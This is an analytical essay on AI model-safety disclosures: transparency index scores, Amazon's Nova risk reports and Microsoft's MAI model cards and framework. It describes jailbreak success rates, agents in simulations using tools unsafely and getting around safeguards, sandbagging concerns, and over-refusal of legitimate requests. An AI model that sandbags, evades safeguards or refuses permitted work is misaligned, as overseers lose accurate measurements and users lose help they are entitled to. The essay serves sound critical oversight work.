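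Alibaba's 26 is not quite comparable with the other scores in the table, because Alibaba did not submit a report. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the team compiled. Part of the gap exists because companies can disclose new information in their own reports, though companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive.

Microsoft is missing partly because it declined to take part. Wan and colleagues list some of the reasons companies gave for declining, without naming the companies: one did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a business-focused company, and a third was too busy. But the team still scored six other companies that submitted no report, choosing them for their importance to the industry. The team assessed the flagship models of May 2025, three months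 before Microsoft released its first large MAI models, which may help explain why it left Microsoft out.

Amazon and Google both scored zero on all four indicators for information about the model. The most basic indicator requires a company to disclose the model's inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture, with no credit for a partial answer. Amazon disclosed the inputs and outputs of Nova Premier but not its size, and did not fully describe the rest. Google withheld architectural details for the same reasons it gave for not disclosing its computing figures. Amazon could have earned another of the four points by stating that its model did not derive from any other model, but it wrote only that its Nova models "are not disclosed to be derived from other models".

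The newest edition listed on the project page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is from December 2025, so the scores don't cover Nova 2, Ergo, Gemini 4, Qwen4-Max or any of the MAI models.

### How Amazon won and lost points

Amazon at first disclosed nothing about the stages of Nova Premier's release. It later added that internal and external customers had used a private beta for four to five weeks before general availability, and the scorers gave it the point for disclosing the stages. Amazon also wrote that, between the beta and general availability, it ran evaluations to reduce risks, so at least some of this work came after outside customers had started using the model. This didn't affect the score, because the indicator covers only what the stages were.

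The scorers gave Amazon a second point for disclosing its risk thresholds. Amazon described a dangerous level of ability in each of three areas and committed not to deploy a model above that level without appropriate safeguards. The scorers did not assess whether the thresholds were low enough or whether Amazon's tests could detect a model that had crossed them.

Amazon lost the point that Stanford CRFM awards for publishing risk evaluations. The indicator requires results for a majority of the risks a company lists. Amazon had listed five (severe risks, harmful content, fairness, robustness and privacy), but Stanford CRFM found published results for only the first two. The same results would have been enough if Amazon had listed only those two risks, so the rule penalises a company for disclosing risks that it considered but published no figures on.

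Amazon also lost the point for outside evaluation before release, even though it named its evaluators and disclosed that it paid them. The scorers objected that it had not disclosed the terms, such as who controlled publication of the results. Without those terms, a reader can't tell whether Amazon could have suppressed an unfavourable finding. Naming the evaluators did earn Amazon a point on the next indicator, which requires only that a company disclose which parties it contracted to evaluate risks.

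### Does a high score mean a safer model?

One objection to the index is that it counts statements and doesn't measure safety. Some of Amazon's points support this. Amazon received one for stating that it did not coordinate evaluations with any government body, and another for stating that it gave nobody special access to Nova. It also received a point for having a process for outsiders to report flaws, although participants must agree not to share their findings with any third party. None of these practices helps the public learn whether Nova is safe.

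The total score can also hide the most relevant answers, because a company could disclose nothing about risks or safeguards and still score 90. OpenAI's 2025 total was 35, lower than Amazon's and Google's, but it earned seven of the ten points for risks and safeguards (the table's last column), more than either company.

Wan and colleagues treat transparency as a means to other goals and don't present the index as a measure of safety. They argue that researchers already test AI models extensively but pay too little attention to the companies that build them. In the 2025 edition, they also tried to stop rewarding empty statements. Previously, a company could win a point by describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. To get credit for a repeatable test, it has to publish the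 code and prompts.

These changes make the disclosures more useful, but a company can still earn points by admitting that it does nothing. There is a good case for allowing this. Amazon stated that it did not coordinate evaluations with governments, so an assessor knows not to look for government results on Nova Premier, whereas silence would have left the question open. The individual answers are therefore much more useful than the total score to someone who wants to know about safety.

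## What do Amazon's safety reports on Nova show?

Amazon has published two reports that measure Nova models against its safety framework, one on Nova Premier in July 2025 and one on Nova 2.0 Lite (which AWS sells as Nova 2 Lite) in January 2026. They give figures on severe risks, which Amazon's technical reports and service cards leave out. Some of the figures are unflattering, and several support a narrower conclusion than the one Amazon drew.

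### The three thresholds

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, at the time of the AI summit in Paris. It has a capability threshold for each of three risks:

- A model crosses the weapons threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction gives a non-expert enough help, beyond public research and tools, to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
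- It crosses the cyber threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, enough extra help to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- It crosses the AI research threshold if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks.

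These definitions contain no numbers, so Amazon has to decide how much help is material and how often a plan must work to count as reliable. The AI research threshold is also very high because it requires full automation, so a model that did 90% of a research team's work would not meet it.

The framework describes two kinds of test. A "maximal capability evaluation" determines the limits of what the model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether the protections are adequate. If the evaluators decide that a model has crossed a threshold, they must report it to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Amazon can still release the model, but only with appropriate safeguards that senior leadership has approved.

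Amazon also promises to publish information about its safety evaluations for each launch and to revisit the framework at least once a year.

### Nova Premier's answers about biology

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) begins its assessment of the weapons threshold with automated tests. Premier was only slightly better than the older Nova Pro at multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry. It improved more on practical laboratory work. When asked to correct an error in a laboratory procedure, Premier chose the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 34% for Pro.

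Nemesys Insights, a firm that assesses weapons risks, then put 120 biology prompts to Premier, and three experts scored each response. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely refuse. Krishna and colleagues report this as a false-negative rate of 61%, which is the share of prompts Premier should have refused but answered.

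They don't state how many of the 120 prompts the experts thought Premier should definitely refuse, but the number can be worked out. The 61% must be a share of those prompts, because 44 is only 56% of the 78 direct answers. The total must then be 72, since 44/71 rounds to 62% and 44/73 to 60%. Premier therefore refused or deflected 28 of the 72 prompts that the experts thought it should definitely refuse (39%) and 14 of the other 48 (29%), a gap small enough to be chance. On this evidence, Premier was not good at telling the two groups apart, although the 48 may include some prompts that the experts considered borderline.

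With only 72 prompts, the 61% is also imprecise. In Premier's technical report, Amazon (2025) calculates 95% margins of error for general ability scores with the standard formula 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n the number of questions, but it doesn't do this for the safety results. For the 61%, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39/72) ≈ 0.11, so the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 50% and 72%. Even 50% contrasts sharply with what Amazon told Stanford's transparency index, which was that Premier responded safely to over 90% of harmful prompts. Both results can be correct, because the experts at Nemesys probably wrote or chose harder prompts than those in a general safety test. The 90% figure alone would give a customer a poor idea of how Premier handled expert questions about biology.

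The miss rate is evidence about safeguards. The evidence about the model's ability comes from the experts, who rated its direct answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this limited analysis that Premier routinely showed an ability that is necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold for biological weapons.

That conclusion is more tentative than the one Amazon published in its technical report at the end of April. Amazon wrote then that its assessments, including uplift studies with Nemesys, had found Premier below the weapons threshold, and that releasing it posed no elevated security risk. But the Nemesys review in the July report isn't an uplift study, so it can't show whether Premier's answers helped more than an internet search would have. It also covers only biology, while the threshold also includes chemical, radiological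 and nuclear weapons. Amazon had engaged Deloitte, the Gomes Group and Nemesys for other tests on biological, chemical and nuclear risks, but the technical report describes the subjects of those tests without giving results.

### Filters and the promise to test maximal capability

Amazon tested hacking skills with 40 public exercises in which a model has to find hidden text by breaking into a practice system or solving a related puzzle. Premier knew more about security than Nova Pro but did not solve a larger share of the exercises. In one exercise, Premier planned an attack correctly, but the runtime filters stopped it before it wrote the final code. Krishna and colleagues attribute several other failures to caution that Premier learned in training, describing them as "likely reflecting alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge".

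This explanation weakens the conclusion. If Premier had the skill and held back, an attacker who got past its training could use that skill, and the exercises underestimate the danger. If Premier couldn't finish the exercises, the result is more reassuring. The published excerpts don't show which is true. Amazon also scored only one response per exercise, which is weak elicitation.

Amazon's own security staff then tried to get Premier to write malware and find unknown vulnerabilities. They concluded that it had capable guardrails because the model deflected their requests or the filters intervened. This result is again evidence about safeguards, but Amazon used it to decide whether the model was below a capability threshold.

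The simulations of AI research had a similar problem. In each of 100 rounds per model, one AI agent generated a scenario and several copies of the tested model worked in it, with access to realistic tools. Other models judged whether the copies had used tools unsafely, got around safeguards or ignored the rules. They flagged 56% of the scenarios with Premier and 33% with Nova Pro. The 23-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Krishna and colleagues suggest that Premier is more likely to do something that gets flagged because it is capable of more complex interactions. They add that, on review, none of the behaviour crossed a threshold.

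That outcome was almost certain, because all three thresholds concern a model's capabilities and these simulations mainly measured its behavior. A model could break the rules in every scenario and still be unable to automate AI research. Amazon had found that its more capable model misbehaved more often, but its framework has no threshold for misbehavior.

METR reviewed logs from the simulations and transcripts of six machine learning tasks. It found no sign of sabotage or deception. However, it noted that the filters had been active and advised Amazon to repeat some of the tests with the safeguards off. Its concern was "sandbagging", which means doing worse on a test than one could. A filter that cuts off an answer can look like sandbagging.

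These tests fit poorly with the promise to measure maximal capability, since testers can't find the limits of an ability while filters are blocking it. Amazon could answer that Nova's weights are closed and that customers and attackers only deal with the model behind its filters. That is a good reason to test the whole service, which the framework does in its safeguards evaluation. But the framework also requires Amazon to guard against people stealing the weights or disabling the guardrails, and a test with the filters on can't show what they would gain. Amazon may have run other tests with the filters off, but the Premier report doesn't describe any.

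In its October 2025 transparency report for the G7, Amazon repeated that it uses maximal capability assessments. It cited the work of Nemesys and METR on Premier as independent verification and didn't mention METR's advice.

### The radiological result for Nova 2.0 Lite

On most of the weapons benchmarks, Lite scored about the same as Premier, Amazon's previous flagship. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Lite scored 29% and Premier 30%, a result Amazon had left out of the Premier report. Krishna and colleagues mention that expert virologists average 22.1%, even with internet access, but don't remark that Lite did better. A model that answers such questions well may still be unable to guide a beginner through the work, so the uplift study matters more.

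Nemesys's study of nearly 800 participants put Lite below the overall weapons threshold but found that it gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by adding to its filters and monitoring. Krishna and colleagues don't report how large the effect was, how many people were in each group, or whether anyone tested the new filters.

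A later paper, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), may supply some of these figures. It describes a large uplift study that Amazon and Nemesys ran on an unnamed model before its release. This is probably the same study, since the companies, the four kinds of weapon and the radiological finding all match, and the Lite report's lead author co-wrote the paper. But the paper counts 527 participants, well short of 800. The larger number might include people whose work the researchers couldn't use, but neither publication explains the difference.

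The participants had a little scientific training but no degree in the field, though the nuclear part required no training. Each wrote a plan for a fictional attack. One group used only the internet, another had the model from the start, and a third worked with the internet for a day and then revised its plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

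Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if, on at least one of the experts' measures, the model improves both plans written from scratch and plans that people revise. Each improvement must be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the scale. They also check whether the model's instruction reaches expert level, whether it contains practical scientific guidance, and whether the plans are reliable enough, judged by how often real plots have succeeded. They conclude that the model provides uplift only if it exceeds all of these criteria.

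| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift over internet search | No | No | Yes | No |
| Share of instruction rated expert-level or better | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Met the reliability criterion in full | No | No | Yes | No |

All four areas met the criterion for practical guidance, and radiological weapons met every other criterion as well. If this was the study of Lite, the result is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that the model was below the threshold "overall". The framework refers to "a CBRN weapon", which includes a radiological one. It has no rule for averaging over the four kinds, so a model that clearly helped with one of them would seem to have crossed the threshold. Amazon could sensibly argue that radiological attacks are less dangerous than a released pathogen, but the framework doesn't make that distinction.

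Under the framework, Amazon could have called the result a crossing and still released the model after reporting it to senior leadership, adding safeguards and testing them. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar process. Amazon trained the model further on the kinds of request that had caused the problem and updated its filters, and in a follow-up test the model no longer exceeded the criteria. They give no figures for that test. The Lite report mentions only the filters and monitoring.

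The paper is also relevant to Amazon's claim that the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirm that its safety systems work. In each of these areas, the model gave scientific or technical instruction for at least 96% of the plans it helped with. The researchers detected this with a keyword search, which is a loose test, but the experts also rated 69% of the chemical instruction as expert-level. If this was the study of Lite, the safety systems let a great deal of such instruction through, and something else must explain the lack of measured uplift.

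The strictness of the rule may be part of the cause. Suppose that expert ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the researchers correct for making 20 comparisons, which means each one needs stronger evidence to count as significant. For chemical weapons, 45 people had the model from the start and 92 worked without it. The standard error of the difference would be 25 × √(1/45 + 1/92) ≈ 4.5 points, and a gain would have to be about 14 points to be significant. A true gain of 10 points, which is large enough to matter under the rule, would then reach significance only about one time in five. The actual spread may be smaller, which would make the study more sensitive. Still, a rule this strict makes false alarms rare but real effects easier to miss, and in a safety test a missed effect is usually the worse error.

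Participants had only six hours for a first plan, and nobody carried one out, so the experts' estimates of success are informed guesses. But the experiment was far larger than its predecessors. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies, the largest of which had 153 participants, and most of the ten covered only biology.

### A gain of three cyber tasks

Krishna and colleagues report a 7.5% improvement for Lite over Nova 1.0 Pro on the same 40 hacking exercises. If each exercise counts as either solved or unsolved, this must mean 7.5 percentage points, or three more exercises solved. A relative gain of 7.5% would be a whole number of exercises only if the older model had solved all 40, which would leave no room for improvement.

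A gain of three tasks is too small to show a real improvement. If Nova 1.0 Pro solved four of the 40 tasks and Lite solved seven, and the two scores are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/40 + 0.175 × 0.825/40) ≈ 0.15, or 15 points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of three tasks to a gain of nine. Because both models attempted the same tasks, they can be compared more precisely task by task. In the best case for Lite, it solved every task the older model solved and three more. If the models were equally good, each of those three differences would be equally likely to favour either model, and all three would favour Lite one time in eight.

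The uncertainty also makes the result less reassuring, because 40 tasks are too few to rule out a considerable gain. The tasks are exercises with known solutions, while the threshold concerns discovering new vulnerabilities. Lite often needed step-by-step guidance, which suggests that it wasn't close to attacking systems by itself but doesn't show how useful it would be to someone who could guide it.

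Amazon also tested Lite on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform with realistic networks and unpublished challenges. The model worked alone at first, then with extra context and finally with a human partner. These tests are closer to the threshold than the public exercises, but the report gives only one figure, an improvement "within 10% of human baseline" in cloud security. That could mean people worked up to 10% better with Lite, or that Lite came within 10% of what people can do. The second would be much more worrying. Krishna and colleagues call the improvement marginal, so they probably mean the first, but they don't state how many testers or tasks there were.

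The definition of the threshold also varies. The cyber section first defines it as enabling a non-expert to find and exploit vulnerabilities, but the framework refers to a moderately skilled actor. A person who already knows some hacking needs less help, so a model could cross the framework's threshold without crossing the one for non-experts. The section's conclusion returns to moderately skilled actors, which suggests carelessness more than an attempt to lower the standard.

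### What the reviewers agreed to

In both reports, Amazon writes that "external reviewers concur" that the model is safe for public release with its current safeguards. METR's statement on Lite, which Krishna and colleagues print in full, is much narrower. METR believes that Lite doesn't cross the AI research threshold, a view "based primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared with us". The statement doesn't cover weapons or cyberattacks, and METR gives no opinion in it on the filters or on whether Amazon should release the model.

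Within that scope, METR's conclusion is well supported. The threshold requires a model to fully automate frontier AI research, and Lite struggled with individual engineering tasks. In one, it copied data between two models of different sizes even though the data wouldn't fit, and in another it designed a model but never trained it. Somewhat better elicitation would hardly have closed so large a gap. Amazon also gave METR information to rule out a serious underestimate of Lite's abilities, and an upper limit on how long staff had used the model before its public release. Amazon didn't publish either, though an outside assessor needs both.

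The Lite report doesn't state whether Amazon followed METR's advice to repeat tests with the safeguards off. It also omits results from the multi-agent simulations, in which Premier had done worse than its predecessor. Amazon writes in the Nova 2 technical report that it ran internal simulations of AI research on Lite, so results presumably exist.

METR has had a larger role at other companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its own evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, in which it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist meant to show that the results weren't misleading. For Anthropic, METR reviewed a company report on the risks of automated research, using some non-public material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's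 report didn't adequately support its conclusion. For Amazon, readers can see METR's comments only where Amazon published them. That doesn't make the statement on Lite less sincere, but METR could disagree with Amazon publicly if it published its own review.

Readers have only Amazon's account of what Nemesys found about weapons risks. For cyberattacks, Amazon names no outside reviewer in either report. Its own security staff did the manual tests on Premier, and in the technical report it attributes the cyber conclusion for Nova 2 to its security team. In the Lite report, Amazon thanks Nemesys for reviewing weapons risks and METR for reviewing AI research, but thanks no one for reviewing cyberattack risks. Yet it says in that report's conclusion that "external audits" confirmed that Lite gives no material help with offensive cyber operations.

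Amazon deserves credit for publishing unfavorable results, which it could have left out if it only wanted to reassure people. It reported that Premier answered most of the biology prompts it should have refused, that its simulations went worse than those of the older model, and that Lite gave meaningful help with radiological planning. It also printed METR's criticism of its test conditions. Amazon names its reviewers for two of the three thresholds, which not every developer does. The criticisms here rely largely on details that Amazon published.

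### When the reports came out

Amazon published Premier's technical report on 30 April 2025 and its risk report 68 days later, on 7 July. Lite became available on 2 December 2025, and its risk report followed 56 days later, on 27 January 2026. The technical reports had already stated that the models were below all three thresholds, so Amazon arguably kept its promise to publish information in connection with each launch. But customers could not see the results behind those statements for about two months.

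Because of the delay, outsiders also can't tell when Amazon acted on the radiological finding for Lite. When Amazon placed Nova 2 below the weapons threshold on launch day, it didn't mention any uplift for radiological weapons. Amazon may have found the problem and added the filters before the launch, but left this important finding out of the technical report. Or it may have found the problem afterwards, which would mean customers had the model for up to eight weeks without the extra filters. The first is more likely if Gupta and colleagues studied Lite, because they write that Amazon put the protections in place before broader deployment.

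Nova 2 Pro is more capable than Lite, but outsiders know less about it. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) introduced Pro as a preview on the same day as Lite. The technical report's conclusions also cover Pro, again without scores. In the Lite report, Krishna and colleagues promise reports on other Nova models only "as they are made generally available".

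Amazon therefore postpones publishing the scores until a model's preview ends. In June 2026, more than six months after the launch, LLM Reference's *Amazon Nova 2 Pro* still listed the model as a preview available to Nova Forge customers. These customers could change the model, so they especially needed to know how close it was to the thresholds before they changed it. Amazon could have published the scores with a note that testing continued, as it did with the conclusions. The practice matters beyond this model now that Amazon is winding down much of Nova in favour of Ergo. According to Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model*, Amazon assessed Ergo for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy, but the article doesn't mention the three thresholds.

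### What paid testers add

Amazon has published more about Chatterbox Labs than about any other commercial firm it pays to test its models. Chatterbox, now part of the software company Red Hat, sells a program that automatically tries to make models misbehave. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, a poster by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues at Amazon and Chatterbox, describes how they used the program on Nova 2. They ran it inside Amazon's network on successive versions of the models during training, and met every two weeks to discuss the results. The people who trained the models received only general findings. No Amazon employee, including those on the testing team, saw the test prompts.

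This design is sensible because it kept Amazon from training its models to pass the test. It also let Amazon find problems while there was time to fix them, which a review of the finished model can't do.

The reports also show that safety didn't improve steadily from version to version. An intermediate version of one model resisted attacks slightly better than a later one, partly because the developers also had to stop the model from refusing harmless requests. Two of the latest versions resisted attacks about equally well on average but were weak against different kinds, and attacks that combined several kinds succeeded more often. For outside assessors, a good result from an early version is therefore poor evidence about the version customers get, and a model with a good average may still be vulnerable to an attack that nearly always works.

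But the poster's text doesn't state how often attacks succeeded against any version, including the ones Amazon released. In a companion paper, *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues give no results, yet conclude that Chatterbox's software provides "unbiased evaluation". Several of the paper's sentences break off in the middle, and in a note under one of the lessons, someone asks whether there is a data point to support it.

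The firms also have a reason to speak well of their client. ActiveFence (2025), which red-teamed the first Nova models, advertises that it helped Amazon build safer models "that meet the highest industry standards". ActiveFence may well have found serious flaws and helped fix them, but a firm that wants more work from Amazon is unlikely to publish any that remain.

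## What has Microsoft published about its MAI models?

Microsoft has published far more than Amazon about how it trained its main in-house model, but very little about whether that model could help someone make a weapon. How much it has published about the other MAI models varies widely.

### The record, model by model

Microsoft's first large in-house text model, MAI-1-preview, appeared on 28 August 2025, apparently without a system card. *Microsoft AI launches first in-house models MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-1-preview* (brainai-pro.pages.dev, 2025) describes plans to use it for some text tasks in Copilot. A later model, MAI-Vision-1, had no system card as of July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*.

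On 2 June 2026 Microsoft announced seven models. It published a model card and a technical paper for the reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, on the day customers could first request access. The other six were MAI-Code-1-Flash for programming, two image models, two speech models and a transcription model. According to *Build 2026*, one of the image models was already available in PowerPoint that day. According to systems-analysis.ru, six of the seven had a model card, a model page, a place in a product or some other route to users at launch, but this count does not show how many had a model card.

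The first customers for MAI-Thinking-1 had Microsoft's main safety evidence from the start, while Amazon's customers waited about two months for theirs. The card doesn't include how long Microsoft's own staff had used the model before its first customers did. The public preview began on 12 August. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the account of training data that EU law requires, has the same date.

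In the summary, Microsoft gives the model's release date as 2 June but says it collected training data as late as July. This may be a slip, because the June card gives a training cut-off of July 2025 and the Foundry listing, Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), labels the version 1 June 2026. But if Microsoft did train the model further over the summer, the June safety results describe a different model from the one now on sale.

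In October, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told staff that a new base model, MAI-Base-2, outperformed the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and needed a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time. It has finished only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, so it isn't yet a product. Microsoft made the comparison privately, using confidential information about OpenAI's models, so outsiders can't check it.

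The November models include MAI Code 2, which is going into the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which only a small group of customers can use at first. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reports that Microsoft will license its models' weights to customers who want to customise them. This makes the weights less closed, so an assessor would need results for the models without Microsoft's filters or safety training.

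### A detailed account of training

Microsoft AI's technical paper, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is more than 100 pages long and mostly about training. It gives the model's size (about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time), its layer-by-layer architecture, the 30 trillion tokens of text in the main training run and the roughly 8,000 chips used. It also reports that the run lost 51 hours to faults and slowdowns. Amazon and Google disclose much less about their models. The 2025 Stanford index does not reflect Microsoft's disclosures, because it did not include the company and was published before the paper.

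Microsoft AI is also candid about its safety training, in which the model writes answers and other models grade them. When the company checked its grader for general quality, it found that 87.8% of the answers that broke its safety policies still scored at least 3 out of 5. If it had averaged the grades, a clear and well-organised answer about making a poison could have earned a reward. It therefore gave every answer that broke the policies the lowest possible reward, regardless of its quality. Other developers can learn from this, but a sound training method doesn't prove that a model is safe.

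The model card adds little. Microsoft AI left six fields with a note that the provider had not supplied the information, including those for supported languages, acceptable use policy and output format. For safety, the card refers readers to the paper.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

Microsoft AI tested whether MAI-Thinking-1 refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones in eight areas, including weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft AI argues that both kinds of mistake matter and that its models must not refuse legitimate requests ["under the guise of safety and compliance"](). A nurse who asks about lethal doses of a drug needs an answer, and refusing her does not make a model meaningfully safer.

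By this measure, MAI-Thinking-1 did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of the eight areas, with one of the largest gains on weapons. But Microsoft AI counts a model as better if it is safer, more helpful or both, so a model could count as better by answering more harmless questions even if it refused fewer harmful ones. Microsoft AI also gave extra weight to test prompts that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. This is a good way to find what to improve, but it gives less weight to the prompts that should worry an assessor most, which are those the model fails every time.

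Microsoft AI also ran about 9,500 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| Model | Simple disguises | Combined disguises | Attacks that adapt to the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 4.4% | 17.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 13.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 17.4% | 25.1% |
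| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 15.0% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 resisted these attacks about as well as its rivals. The rivals' results include their providers' filters, so the comparison puts MAI-Thinking-1 at a disadvantage if Microsoft AI tested it without filters. Still, more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks worked, and the figures don't show how dangerous the resulting answers were.

Before release, each version of the model had to reach a pass mark on a set of safety tests and do no worse than the last accepted version. Microsoft AI sets the mark by comparing recent versions and finding the point beyond which more safety would mean too great a loss of quality or too many needless refusals. The mark rises as training improves. But it depends on what Microsoft AI can currently achieve, so a pass doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

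### No tests for severe risks

Red-teamers working for Microsoft AI tested MAI-Thinking-1 on more than 2,170 scenarios over 15 rounds, each with five to ten turns of conversation. They worked mainly in English and did not test the model as an agent that uses tools. But Microsoft sells it for agentic coding, in which it edits files and runs tests. In the Foundry listing, Microsoft warns that it hasn't evaluated the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted material without human oversight or technical controls.

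After Microsoft AI trained the model on what the red-teamers had found, attacks in the most important categories succeeded about 22% less often. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether this was a fall from 50% to 39% or from 5% to 3.9%.

The paper also has a section on independent red-teaming, but one of the teams was Microsoft's own AI Red Team. The others were outside firms that Microsoft AI doesn't name, although it does name Surge AI, whose raters compared how helpful the models were. The red teams found that requests the model refused in English could succeed in Yoruba, Khmer and four other languages. Microsoft AI reports that further training closed much of this gap, but gives no figures.

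Neither group ran the tests that matter most for severe risks. To its credit, Microsoft AI says plainly that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift were "out of scope for this release". The safety chapters contain no uplift study, no test of hazardous biology and no hacking exercises. The one cybersecurity benchmark, CyberSecEval, measures whether the model writes insecure code by mistake, not whether it can break into a network.

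There is a reasonable case for it, since MAI-Thinking-1 is weaker than models already on the market. It scored 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3%. But general scores don't always show what a model could do after a little more training. For example, in the same paper, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60% on a test of copying and counting in long texts, far below the best result of 95%. A much smaller model from the same family scored over 90% after training on only 1,000 examples. Microsoft AI takes this as a weakness of the benchmark, but customers who can train MAI models further could make similar gains on harmful tasks.

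The argument based on the models' weakness may also stop holding soon, because Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, expects the computing power used to train frontier models to grow another thousandfold in three years.

### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

Microsoft published more about dangerous abilities for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model that finds and fixes software flaws. It runs only inside MDASH, Microsoft's code-scanning system, and only for customers Microsoft has approved. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the release date.

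Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, report that MDASH scored 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, using the new model for most of the work and GPT-5.4 for the hardest part. They later clarified that this score counts any input that crashes the program. MDASH scores 86.3% when it has to submit a single input that triggers the known flaw.

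By itself, the model scored 31% at exploiting flaws in web applications and zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a test of writing working attacks. The zeros may understate the model's ability, because Microsoft AI used a simple test setup and the release version of the model, which it had trained to avoid offensive cyber work. As with Amazon's tests of Nova Premier, some of the failures may have been refusals, and the card doesn't report how many.

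Microsoft's AI Red Team then tested the model's ability to write malware and develop complete attacks, ran an automated system that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations, and had security experts try realistic attacks by hand. The card gives no results for these tests. An unnamed third party also assessed the model and made no "critical-severity findings", but it may have found serious problems one level below that. Microsoft AI also says it trained the model to forget material on weapons and violence, but does not show how well this worked.

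Restricted access may be the strongest safeguard here. MDASH runs code in isolated environments without an internet connection, and an attacker would first have to become an approved customer. This protection depends on how carefully Microsoft vets its customers, not on whether the model refuses requests.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), tracks five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy; loss of control (a model that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down); and harmful manipulation. Microsoft rates the risk from a capability as low, medium, high or critical, but it has defined these levels for only the first three capabilities.

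| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Meaningful help for someone with a science education to make a known weapon, or for an expert to make a new one | Much lower barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon, or meaningful help for an expert to make a highly dangerous new one |
| Cyberattacks | Meaningful help for a low-to-medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive attacks | Meaningful help for a low-skilled person to exploit major vulnerabilities, or new ways for experts to attack hardened targets |
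| Autonomy | Completes varied tasks worth several days of human work, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

Amazon's only threshold for AI research also requires full automation, so Microsoft's high level gives a much earlier warning.

Microsoft first screens a model with general benchmarks in areas like scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier abilities, testers assess it more deeply and should try to bring out its full abilities, for example by training it further or giving it tools. Experts who aren't on the development team decide whether to involve outsiders. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or low before release. If Microsoft can't do this, it promises to pause development and deployment. The executives responsible for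 AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

A model is rated low risk for weapons if it offers only public information or "does not respond" to questions about such weapons. This definition is flawed because a model that is able to explain how to make a pathogen but refuses could count as low risk, even though the rating is meant to describe the model before safeguards. Only thorough elicitation would reveal that the model has this capability.

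In the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft promised to revisit the list of capabilities frequently. A year later it added loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. The initial screening now covers models that count as frontier models under rules such as the EU's AI Act, as well as models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned. After the first deeper assessment of a model, Microsoft now does another only if the risk changes materially, for example because customers gain the ability to fine-tune the model. Microsoft will discuss improvements to the framework at least once a year and publish material changes within 30 days.

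### Can readers check that Microsoft applied it?

Microsoft promises in the framework to publish each model's risk classification. There is no classification in the June card for MAI-Thinking-1, the safety chapters of the paper, or the card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

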